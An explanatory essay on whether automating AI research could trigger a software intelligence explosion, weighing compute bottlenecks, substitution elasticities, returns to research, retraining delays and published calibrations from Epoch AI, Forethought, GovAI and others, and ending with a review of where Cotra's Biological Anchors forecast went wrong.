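Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about 10% of that paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models.

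The estimate combines press reports of OpenAI's total spending with guesses about each final run. GPT-4.5, the most expensive model, probably used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At $2 per chip-hour, running 65,000 chips for 120 days would have cost about $370 million. The spending figures come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter of the year.

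Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at 22.6% of R&D compute spending for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the operations performed than of the money spent.

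Both sides can cite these figures. Companies would hardly spend several times as much on exploration as on the final product if they could work out the answers by thinking. But with so much spent on experiments, better thinking could also save a lot. If a company learns nothing from half of its experiments, an AI researcher that could identify them in advance would let it run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips.

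### Trading thought for computing

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. The usual choice is the kind that Demirer and colleagues applied to code and human effort, with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

Y = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*Y* is the amount of research done per year, *K* is experimental compute, and *L* is research labour, human or AI. All three start at 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*.

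Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 1,000 while computing stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(½ + ½/1,000), which is about 2. At an elasticity of 1, output is the square root of 1,000, or about 32. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is ½ and output is (½ + ½ × √1,000)², or 266. The same increase in labour can therefore double the pace of research or multiply it by hundreds. The table adds two intermediate elasticities and other amounts of labour:

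| Elasticity | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 1 million | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | no limit |

If the elasticity is below 1, computing sets a ceiling on research. The ceiling also depends on the weights of labour and computing, which nobody has measured well. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling would be 5 if labour had a weight of 80%, but only 1.25 if labour had a weight of 20%.

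The ceiling rises with the supply of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If that tripled its experimental compute, a ceiling of 2 would become 6. So even with a severe bottleneck, research would speed up as computing grew, unless each experiment also needed more computing than before.

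### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to measure the elasticity for AI research, using how companies respond to prices. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of computing and companies respond by using 20% more computing per employee, the elasticity is about 2. If they use only 5% more, it is about 0.5. The data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

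Two versions of the formula gave contradictory answers. The estimated elasticity is 2.58 when the input is the raw amount of research computing, but −0.10 when the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments about as large as the company's biggest training runs. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

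Both answers come from the fact that computing took a growing share of research budgets. Each operation became much cheaper relative to wages over the same period, so it looks as though companies were replacing people with cheap computing. But models grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, as they would if people could not replace them.

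The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. Wu's later work with Denain suggests that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on everything else as on final training runs. A different ratio would not change the estimates if it stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

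The constant ratio is a particular problem for the second version, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. That version's estimate therefore depends entirely on how headcounts moved with wages and computing prices, and the headcounts include salespeople and managers as well as researchers. The first version is not robust either. Its elasticity falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, below the dividing line, with a different way of calculating computing prices.

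Whitfill and Wu say it is not obvious which version is right, and later work has not settled it. Cunningham and colleagues say one of the biggest unknowns is how AI companies divide their research budgets between people, data and computing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experimental compute out of its model and leaves the question to future research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes randomising compute budgets. For example, a company could give some randomly chosen research teams twice as many chips as others and compare their progress. That would avoid most of the problems with historical data, but only a company with a lot of chips could do it.

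### Could AI researchers manage with fewer chips?

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that computing is a weaker bottleneck than other industries would suggest. He reports that economists' estimates for the wider economy imply a maximum speed-up of 2 to 100 times if computing is fixed and labour is unlimited. One estimate for American manufacturing, an elasticity of 0.7, implies a maximum of about six times. He thinks the elasticity for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1.

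The economists' estimates may be a poor guide. They typically come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, so applying them to a thousandfold increase is a large extrapolation. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much progress would speed up if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was that progress would be six times as fast, but a survey of eight people's guesses is weak evidence.

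His other reasons concern the experiments themselves:

- Researchers could run smaller ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing.
- They could choose experiments better, find mistakes in the code before a run starts, and stop a run as soon as the result is clear.
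- They could write more efficient algorithms. If a model of a given ability takes half as much computing to train, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models.

Small experiments can mislead, however. Some changes help small models and hurt large ones, and some methods don't work at all until a model is good enough. Researchers probably could not have developed today's reasoning training on GPT-2, because it almost never produced a correct chain of reasoning to reward. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with the amount of computing. Researchers would have missed most of that advantage in a single tiny experiment, but they would have seen the trend by running several experiments of different sizes.

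More efficient algorithms may not relieve the bottleneck either. Companies use much of the gain to train more capable models, so experiments near the frontier also need more computing. If progress depends on those experiments, greater efficiency does not let companies run more of them.

Davidson replies that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years, and that it did not. The largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI computing during that time, so the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments. His argument is strong against an elasticity close to zero but weaker against one of 0.7, because the number of researchers rose steeply over the same period and may have made up for the lost experiments. Estimates of algorithmic progress also differ too much to show whether it stayed steady.

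Forethought concedes, however, that researchers may have found good algorithms easily because each increase in computing let them work at a scale nobody had explored. With a fixed stock of chips, those easy discoveries would run out.

Davidson chose his own range for the elasticity partly by judging which speed-ups are plausible. After talking to AI researchers, he finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman labour would speed up progress less than tenfold, so he rejects the elasticities that imply this. He admits that a sceptic could instead accept that the maximum speed-up is low.

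He also says the choice between 0.83 and 1 makes little difference while AI labour is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution. In the table above, that holds at 10 times, but at 1,000 times the gap is already threefold. He gives a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which he defines as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year without new hardware.

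### Training takes time as well as chips

More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but that saves no time when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. If each takes two weeks, the company can complete only 26 in a row in a year. It could finish each experiment sooner by spreading it over more chips, but only until the chips spend most of their time exchanging data.

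The longest waits come from training a leading model from scratch, which takes about three months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) asks whether these runs would stop automated research from speeding up. It starts from a rough guess that software has to double in quality five times before the AI researchers running on it can double the pace of progress. (Whether that guess is right depends on the returns to research.)

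To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company must also halve the length of its training runs. It can do this by using one more doubling of software efficiency to train an equally good model with half the computing, instead of training a better one. So it needs six doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining causes a proportionally longer delay in faster scenarios. If the pace would otherwise double after one doubling of efficiency, retraining raises the requirement to two.

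A second calculation gives much longer delays. It assumes that AI has just taken over all of the research and that software is improving about ten times as fast as today, while the first training run still takes 30 or 100 days. In the model, capability eventually becomes infinite, which is impossible in practice but gives a common end point for comparing the cases:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months if the first run takes 30 days | Months if the first run takes 100 days |
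|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The two calculations differ because the first assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up. The second is more realistic if full automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their runs. Both assume that a company can shorten a run by spreading it over more chips. If that stops working, the delays could be much longer. But some improvements, such as better tools, better prompts or short periods of additional training, don't require retraining from scratch.

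Forethought concludes that an explosion in less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs first shrink to about a month, or improvements that skip retraining prove large. But even the longest time in the table is just over two years. Training time is therefore a good reason to doubt an explosion within weeks, though it gives little reason to expect a delay of decades.

### What would a slower company achieve?

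Nobody has observed a company with thousands of superhuman researchers, but people may have better intuitions about a company with too little labour. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, imagine three companies with the same total amount of computing:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
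| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | no better than today's median | like today's leading companies | all world-class |
| Total computing | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

AutomatedCorp is an imagined company with 200,000 AI researchers who each think 50 times as fast as a person, so it would fit 50 years of work into one calendar year. Readers have to ignore some awkward details, such as a large training run taking longer than SlowCorp's week.

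Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's output in a tenth of the time or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so he expects a similar speedup, at least tenfold and probably about twentyfold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be much slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp hardly any faster, needs to explain why the two steps differ.

The production function offers one explanation. At an elasticity of 0.5, cutting labour to a tenth reduces output to 18% of its original level, while multiplying labour by ten raises output only 1.8-fold. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a wheat farm, which would suffer badly with a hundredth of its water but gain little from a hundred times as much. Companies already try to balance spending on people and chips, so they may well be near the point where extra labour alone stops helping.

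They have two answers. One is that progress can't depend much on a precise balance between researchers and computing, because the computing used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and the research has kept producing results. This is less convincing if the computing needed for a useful experiment also grew. The better answer is that companies can't hire researchers who think 50 times faster at any salary, so today's balance isn't evidence of how useful such researchers would be. Aliens who had the same chips but thought much more slowly than we do could use the same argument to conclude, wrongly, that human researchers would hardly help them.

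The thought experiment helps expose inconsistent intuitions, but it can't measure the gain. The figures of 10 and 20 are guesses. Someone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp can consistently expect little from AutomatedCorp.

### Brakes inside the laboratory

In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI speeds up AI research first twofold and later a hundredfold or more. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained open language models, argues in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that this could happen only if the main obstacles to research were writing code and using chips efficiently. In his experience, research depends more on examining messy data, building intuition and taking a chance on large training runs.

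Lambert gives an example from his own work on the model Tülu 3. A small set of artificial examples, meant to teach the model to follow instructions, unexpectedly improved its mathematics and reasoning too. Lambert calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily improving a score. But automated researchers can also make lucky finds, and should make more of them if they run more trials. The example is better evidence that research needs experiments than that it needs people. Forethought also considered whether the supply of training data could be a bottleneck, and doubts that it would stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating.

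Lambert also expects company budgets to slow automated research. Leading laboratories are so short of chips that he doubts they will let AI researchers freely use billions of dollars' worth of computing. Most computing goes to fairly predictable improvements for the next model, and some is needed to serve customers. A company that expected quick returns from automated research would presumably change its priorities, so Lambert suggests watching how companies divide computing between research and serving customers. If research's share is shrinking, they probably don't expect explosive returns from it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development and $1.8 billion on serving customers in 2024, but figures for one year can't show whether research's share is shrinking.

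A reader's reply to Interconnects argues that much faster progress is possible. *AI 2027* assumes that going from automating engineering to automating all of research would take people about five years without help from AI, so it already allows for the messy parts of research. The reader expects automated engineering alone to make research about three times as fast, compared with five times in the scenario. Much larger gains would come only once AI was better than people at the whole job, including judging data and choosing what to try.

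In August 2026, Anthropic judged that its research was not yet going twice as fast, which fits Lambert's prediction of a great deal of progress without an obvious acceleration. Greenblatt and Lifland would also expect this at this stage, because their twentyfold gain applies only after AI can do all of the research.

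## Can AI progress sustain its own acceleration?

Once AI does all of the research, better software speeds up progress by letting the same chips run more AI researchers. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. If the number of AI researchers grows faster than the work needed for each improvement, progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour or hardware, so the acceleration is self-sustaining. If the work grows faster, progress slows down.

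Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this race in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine AI researchers that each write one paper a month. A single AI has to write two papers, which takes two months, before the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish it in six weeks, and every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and every later doubling takes 50% longer than the last. Progress therefore speeds up if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the previous one, and slows down if it takes more.

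### The Jones model

Economists describe the race with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *L* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, some of them repeat one another's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives

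growth rate = L^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, a fourfold gain in efficiency halves the growth rate, and restoring that rate takes twice as many researchers. Efficiency then doubles twice for each doubling in the number of researchers, so the returns to research, which equal λ/β in general, are 2.

Unlike most products, AI could do the research that improves it. If AI does all of this research on a fixed stock of chips, the number of researchers, *L*, grows in proportion to software efficiency, *A*, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as efficiency improves if λ is larger than β, meaning the returns to research are above 1.

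### A first doubling of six months

Suppose that AI does all the research, the hardware is fixed, no work is duplicated, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If the returns are *r*, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, and twice as many researchers share it. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, or 0.89 times at returns of 1.2 and 1.19 times at returns of 0.8.

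| Gain in efficiency | Time at returns of 0.8 | Time at returns of 1 | Time at returns of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 3.6 years | 2.5 years | 2.0 years |
| 1,000-fold (10) | 12 years | 5 years | 3.1 years |
| 1 million-fold (20) | 82 years | 10 years | 4.1 years |
| 1 billion-fold (30) | 476 years | 15 years | 4.4 years |
| Infinite | never | never | 4.6 years |

The returns make only a modest difference over the first few doublings. A company with noisy measurements might not know for a year or two whether its progress was speeding up or slowing down. Even at returns of 0.8, efficiency improves 32-fold in under four years with no new chips. The returns matter much more for a millionfold gain, which takes four years in the higher-return case and a lifetime at 0.8.

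At returns of 1.2, the doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into 4.6 years. This can't happen, because any task needs some computing, so there is a limit to what software can get out of a fixed set of chips. Near that limit, more research achieves almost nothing, and returns fall towards zero. Acceleration stops earlier, when returns fall below 1. Training and testing also limit the acceleration, since the seventeenth doubling would have to take less than a month.

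Eth and Davidson accept that AI progress has a limit, but they see no good reason to expect it just above the level of the first AI that can do all the research. Humans are presumably the first animals clever enough to do science rather than the cleverest possible. Training such an AI will also probably take far more computing than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient. There may therefore be room for a thousandfold gain before progress reaches the limit.

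### How large are the returns?

No company has fully automated its research, so researchers estimate the returns from human work by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson report that efficiency grew by about 28% a year, while the supply of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. That gives returns of 4, though they warn that this figure rests on questionable assumptions.

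For AI software, Eth and Davidson's best guess is between 1 and 4. They start from estimates that are mostly lower, such as 1.4 for image recognition and 0.8 for computer chess, and raise them because efficiency figures miss some improvements, such as better prompts and new abilities. But past researchers also had more computing power every year. To allow for fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lower their range to between 0.5 and 2, so progress could either speed up or slow down.

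Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, which studies AI governance, lists other published estimates next to his own in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. They come from Davidson and Houlden (2025), Erdil and colleagues (2024), and Ho and Whitfill (2025):

| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
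| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the five ranges extend both above and below 1. The estimates for AI may also need to be lowered to account for fixed hardware, as Eth and Davidson's did.

Progress could still be fast if returns were below 1. In an example from Eth and Davidson, full automation cuts the time for the first doubling to one month. At returns of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but AI software still improves about 30-fold within the first year.

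### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the idea of runaway self-improvement rests on growth assumptions that nobody has properly defended. The hypothesis requires intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate until machines are far more intelligent than people. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence. He doubts it because good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold back the whole process, and physical limits eventually stop any growth. He also notes that exponential growth in computing has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings.

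Ideas do become harder to find, but that does not settle the question. The chip research that sustained Moore's law grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times. Each doubling of research effort therefore yielded about five doublings of density. If chips had been able to do the work of chip designers, returns that high would have been more than enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The linear gains are also weaker evidence than they look, because the same progress can be linear in one unit and exponential in another.

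Thorstad's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. A thousandfold gain takes ten doublings, and the returns would have to stay above 1 throughout for progress to keep accelerating. Nobody has data on how these returns behave when the hardware stops growing. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, cites Thorstad in calling sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date. The report adds that friction usually turns such growth into an S-curve long before then, though nobody knows when that would happen in automated AI research.

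### Is AI helping enough yet?

Today, people still do much of the research, so an efficiency gain does not raise research effort in proportion. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add two links to the chain. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI makes research more productive. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

returns to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain per unit of efficiency > 1

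They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and obtain the threshold in three steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Research effort, which includes staff and computing, also roughly triples, so the returns are 1.
2. Each doubling of training compute has raised the index by about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a doubling of efficiency does the same.
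3. At returns of 1, the next doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research. To keep up the pace, 4.5 extra points must therefore double research productivity, which works out at about 15% per point.

Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive. (The 15% is a continuously compounded rate, equivalent to 17% compounded once per point.)

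To estimate the actual gain, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI on engineering tasks. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In Anthropic's survey, staff reported a fourfold gain in output, or 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold gain over those 16 points.

The true figure may be well below 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and in August 2026 Anthropic did not believe its research as a whole had even doubled in speed. A twofold gain over 16 points would be about 4% per point.

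But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would have averaged about 17% per point, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is no more certain than the returns. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho now guesses, and research effort still triples, the returns are about 2 and the threshold falls to 7%, so the estimated 9% would be enough. If the returns are 0.5, the threshold is 31%. The calibration is therefore reasonable evidence that the feedback was too weak in mid-2026, but it leaves a lot of room for error.

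### Spurts and narrow gains

Even if progress passes the threshold, it can fall back below it. If training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them, then even eliminating all the computing that process uses would make training only twice as efficient. Amdahl's law also applies here, and Cunningham and colleagues expect it to produce "growth spurts" that end when AI has used up the improvements it can make.

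A METR test shows a similar pattern. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human work produced steadier gains, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, so they are weak evidence about AI research in general.

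A shortage of training data could also weaken the feedback. So could a shortage of computing, since some algorithms help only on bigger computers. In an extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping once a company stopped adding chips. But researchers may have found such algorithms because they had more computing every year. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs.

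More capable AI can relieve some of these shortages by bringing in revenue to buy chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues leave this effect out of their calibration, partly because it works more slowly. It could keep progress accelerating even if software improvements alone could not, but the acceleration would then depend on how fast companies can build.

They also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. To speed up its own development, an AI only needs to be good at finding better algorithms. Progress could therefore accelerate in programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check quickly, while skills that are harder to test improve at the old pace. In that case, an explosion in AI research would not make superhuman machine intelligence arrive much sooner, because that also requires broad capabilities. But a narrow system might discover a much better way to learn and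 use it to pick up the other skills.

### A model with two conditions

The Jones model treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

He instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. He defines capability as the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency as how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing. Acceleration can sustain itself only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the overall pace of research. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks without adding any AI labour.

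The returns for each condition must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates, giving half the weight to the falling cost of running models of a fixed ability, and gets growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, so efficiency doubled 1.07 times for each doubling of staff.

The estimate for capability takes more steps because nobody has a list of all the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli assumes AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. He uses METR's tasks to estimate how working time is spread over tasks of different lengths, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he credits 46% of its growth to software. He then calculates how quickly the remaining human tasks stop limiting research,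 and gets returns of 3.45.

Both returns are above 1, but the efficiency returns are only slightly above it, and that result depends on choices that could reasonably have been different. One of the four estimates counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of computing, and it is far lower than the others. Without it, the efficiency returns rise to about 1.26. If research effort includes computing for experiments as well as staff, they fall to 0.8. These figures are close to the two cases in the six-month example, so the same evidence is compatible with either an explosion or a slowdown.

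The capability returns have a larger margin, but they depend on a spread of task lengths estimated from only 15 METR tasks, each of which takes people more than four hours. If Tadepalli had fitted the spread to all tasks longer than one hour, the returns would have been about 1.4.

To see how much the uncertainty matters, he drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on the published evidence. The efficiency condition held in 56% of the draws, the capability condition in 85%, and both in 49%.

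Tadepalli warns that 49% is the share of combinations that pass his test, not the probability of an intelligence explosion, and that the share depends on the ranges he chose. The data are also noisy and describe past rather than current AI development. The simulation is better evidence of which input matters most. Both conditions held in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

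His model also includes only the computing that runs AI researchers, leaving out what they need for experiments and for training the next model. If computing for either is a serious bottleneck, acceleration could fail even when both conditions hold. The model could also underestimate the potential for acceleration. It assumes that some tasks always remain for people, so it cannot describe fully automated research. It also counts superhuman judgement about what to try next only as greater efficiency at that one task.

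### Why the two papers differ

Cunningham and colleagues find the feedback too weak, while Tadepalli finds it close to the borderline. Their assumptions differ in several ways:

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the feedback strong enough now? | Would it eventually be strong enough if past rates held? |
| Research | One total of people, AI and computing | Separate tasks, some of which only people can do |
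| Measure of capability | Epoch Capabilities Index | METR's time horizon |
| Evidence of AI's help | What Anthropic's staff report | The share of work within AI's reach |
| Computing for experiments | Part of research effort | Left out |
| Can one strong factor make up for a weak one? | Yes, because the factors multiply | No, because both conditions must hold |

Both results can be right, because AI may help too little now to sustain its own acceleration but enough once it has taken over more of the work. Tadepalli needs more assumptions to look that far ahead, especially that a longer time horizon on METR's tidy tasks means AI can take over real research.

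Both papers put the returns to research, or to efficiency, close to 1, but their agreement is not independent confirmation because they share some estimates of algorithmic efficiency and use similar figures for staff growth. An error in those numbers would affect both results.

### How fast could the loop turn?

Neither calibration includes the time it takes to build and test a new model. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds this delay to a similar model. He uses a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, which grows when each patient infects more than one other person:

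R = research gain from better AI × share that reaches the next model / rate at which progress gets harder

The effect of a small improvement grows from one model to the next if *R* is above 1. Testing and implementation affect *R* by limiting how much of the potential gain reaches the next model. If half of that gain is lost because ideas fail their tests or nobody has time to implement them, *R* is half as large. Slow or unreliable testing can therefore keep *R* below 1 even at a company with brilliant AI researchers.

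The length of the development cycle then limits the speed. However many researchers a company has, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most a factor of *R* per cycle. If *R* is 1.5, the limit is 2.25-fold a year when a new model takes six months, and about fivefold when it takes three. These numbers are only illustrations, since Burtsev does not estimate *R* for any real company.

His model also shows that a steep capability curve is poor evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, because more chips and people can speed up progress without changing *R*. And a company could pass the threshold well before its progress visibly sped up.

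Genewein and colleagues call the dynamics of self-improvement "poorly understood". They think self-improvement could fizzle out because companies cannot develop good tests fast enough. These tests would have to measure general intelligence in systems that are better than their testers, and provide those systems with frequent feedback. The resources needed for each further improvement could also grow too quickly.

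They worry less that research will get harder. The chip industry took about four decades to reach 18 times as many researchers, whereas a company might run 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours by taking chips from other work. But the company can do this only once, because it soon runs out of other work to take chips from. The copies would also still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

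Genewein and colleagues suggest looking for scaling laws of self-improvement, which would predict from early results where progress will level off. That would require data that AI companies mostly keep private. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. They found almost no public data on how much companies spend on running AI researchers.

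## How do forecasts change with the assumed bottlenecks?

Companies haven't published these figures, so forecasters guess them, and a different guess can move a forecast by decades. Well-known forecasts of human-level AI range from 2028 to 2116, partly because forecasters disagree about delays and partly because they are predicting different events, from a program that passes four tests to the automation of every human job.

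### Six more doublings

Claude Mythos Preview reached a METR time horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026. Six doublings from 16 hours would give 1,024 hours, about half a year of full-time work, and twelve would give 65,536 hours, a career of about 33 years.

| Assumption about each doubling | Months to 1,024 hours | Months to 65,536 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Always 4 months | 24 | 48 |
| Always 7 months | 42 | 84 |
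| 4 months at first, each 10% shorter than the last | 19 | 29 |
| 4 months at first, each 10% longer than the last | 31 | 86 |
| 4 months for the first year, then 8 months | 36 | 84 |

In the last row, a bottleneck appears after a year and halves the growth rate. It delays the first milestone by 12 months and the second by 36, because more of the growth needed to reach the second happens at the slower rate.

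Early measurements would barely distinguish these cases. The first two doublings take 7.6 months if each is 10% shorter than the last and 8.4 months if each is 10% longer. But the twelfth doubling finishes almost five years later in the second case.

A 1,024-hour horizon would not by itself show superhuman intelligence. Skilled people can finish the tasks used to measure the horizon, and the model would fail half of those that take people 1,024 hours. If its success rate falls with task length as in the earlier example (β = 1), it would reach 80% success only on tasks of up to 256 hours. METR's tasks are also mostly software problems, a small part of intellectual work.

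Forecasters therefore have to decide what horizon their target requires. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, wonders in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) whether a horizon of one month at 80% reliability is enough or 100 years is needed. The two are about ten doublings apart, which would take more than three years at four months per doubling.

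### What Cotra got wrong

Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report, the landmark forecast of the early 2020s, estimated how many computing operations it would take to train an AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, and when somebody could afford them. Nobody knew how many operations it would take, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses. The highest counted the computing done by every animal brain in evolutionary history, about 10^45 operations. OpenAI had used about 10^23 to train GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020. Cotra's median date for when somebody could afford the training was around 2050.

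*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, checked Cotra's assumptions against Epoch AI's data. She was close on how fast spending would grow and chips would get cheaper. But she expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by 30% a year, and Epoch's figure is 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors, she forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

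Her figure was low partly because she expected bottlenecks. Her main source, a study of image recognition, implied that efficiency grew by almost 70% a year. She lowered that mainly because researchers could not yet practise on the kind of system she was forecasting, and because building it might require separate advances in vision, language and movement. Both reasons were sensible, but progress was faster than even the unadjusted figure.

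According to the review, computing must grow by about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. (Cotra's own date was later than 2042, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow.) A tenfold error in the computing required moves the date by less than two years at either rate. Critics mostly attacked Cotra's strange-looking guesses about evolution and the brain, which mattered much less than the growth rate.

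The blogger Nostalgebraist made a better criticism, warning that a complicated model can depend on one or two weak inputs, and briefly mentioned algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky rejected the whole method because he expected a new paradigm to make it irrelevant. No such paradigm has appeared, but he also expected AI to arrive earlier than Cotra did, and most forecasters have since moved their estimates earlier. By 2022, Cotra had moved hers to 2040.

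The review treats a date in the 2050s as no longer plausible, but it has tested only Cotra's growth rates, since the forecast event has not happened. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency is also only one of several competing estimates.

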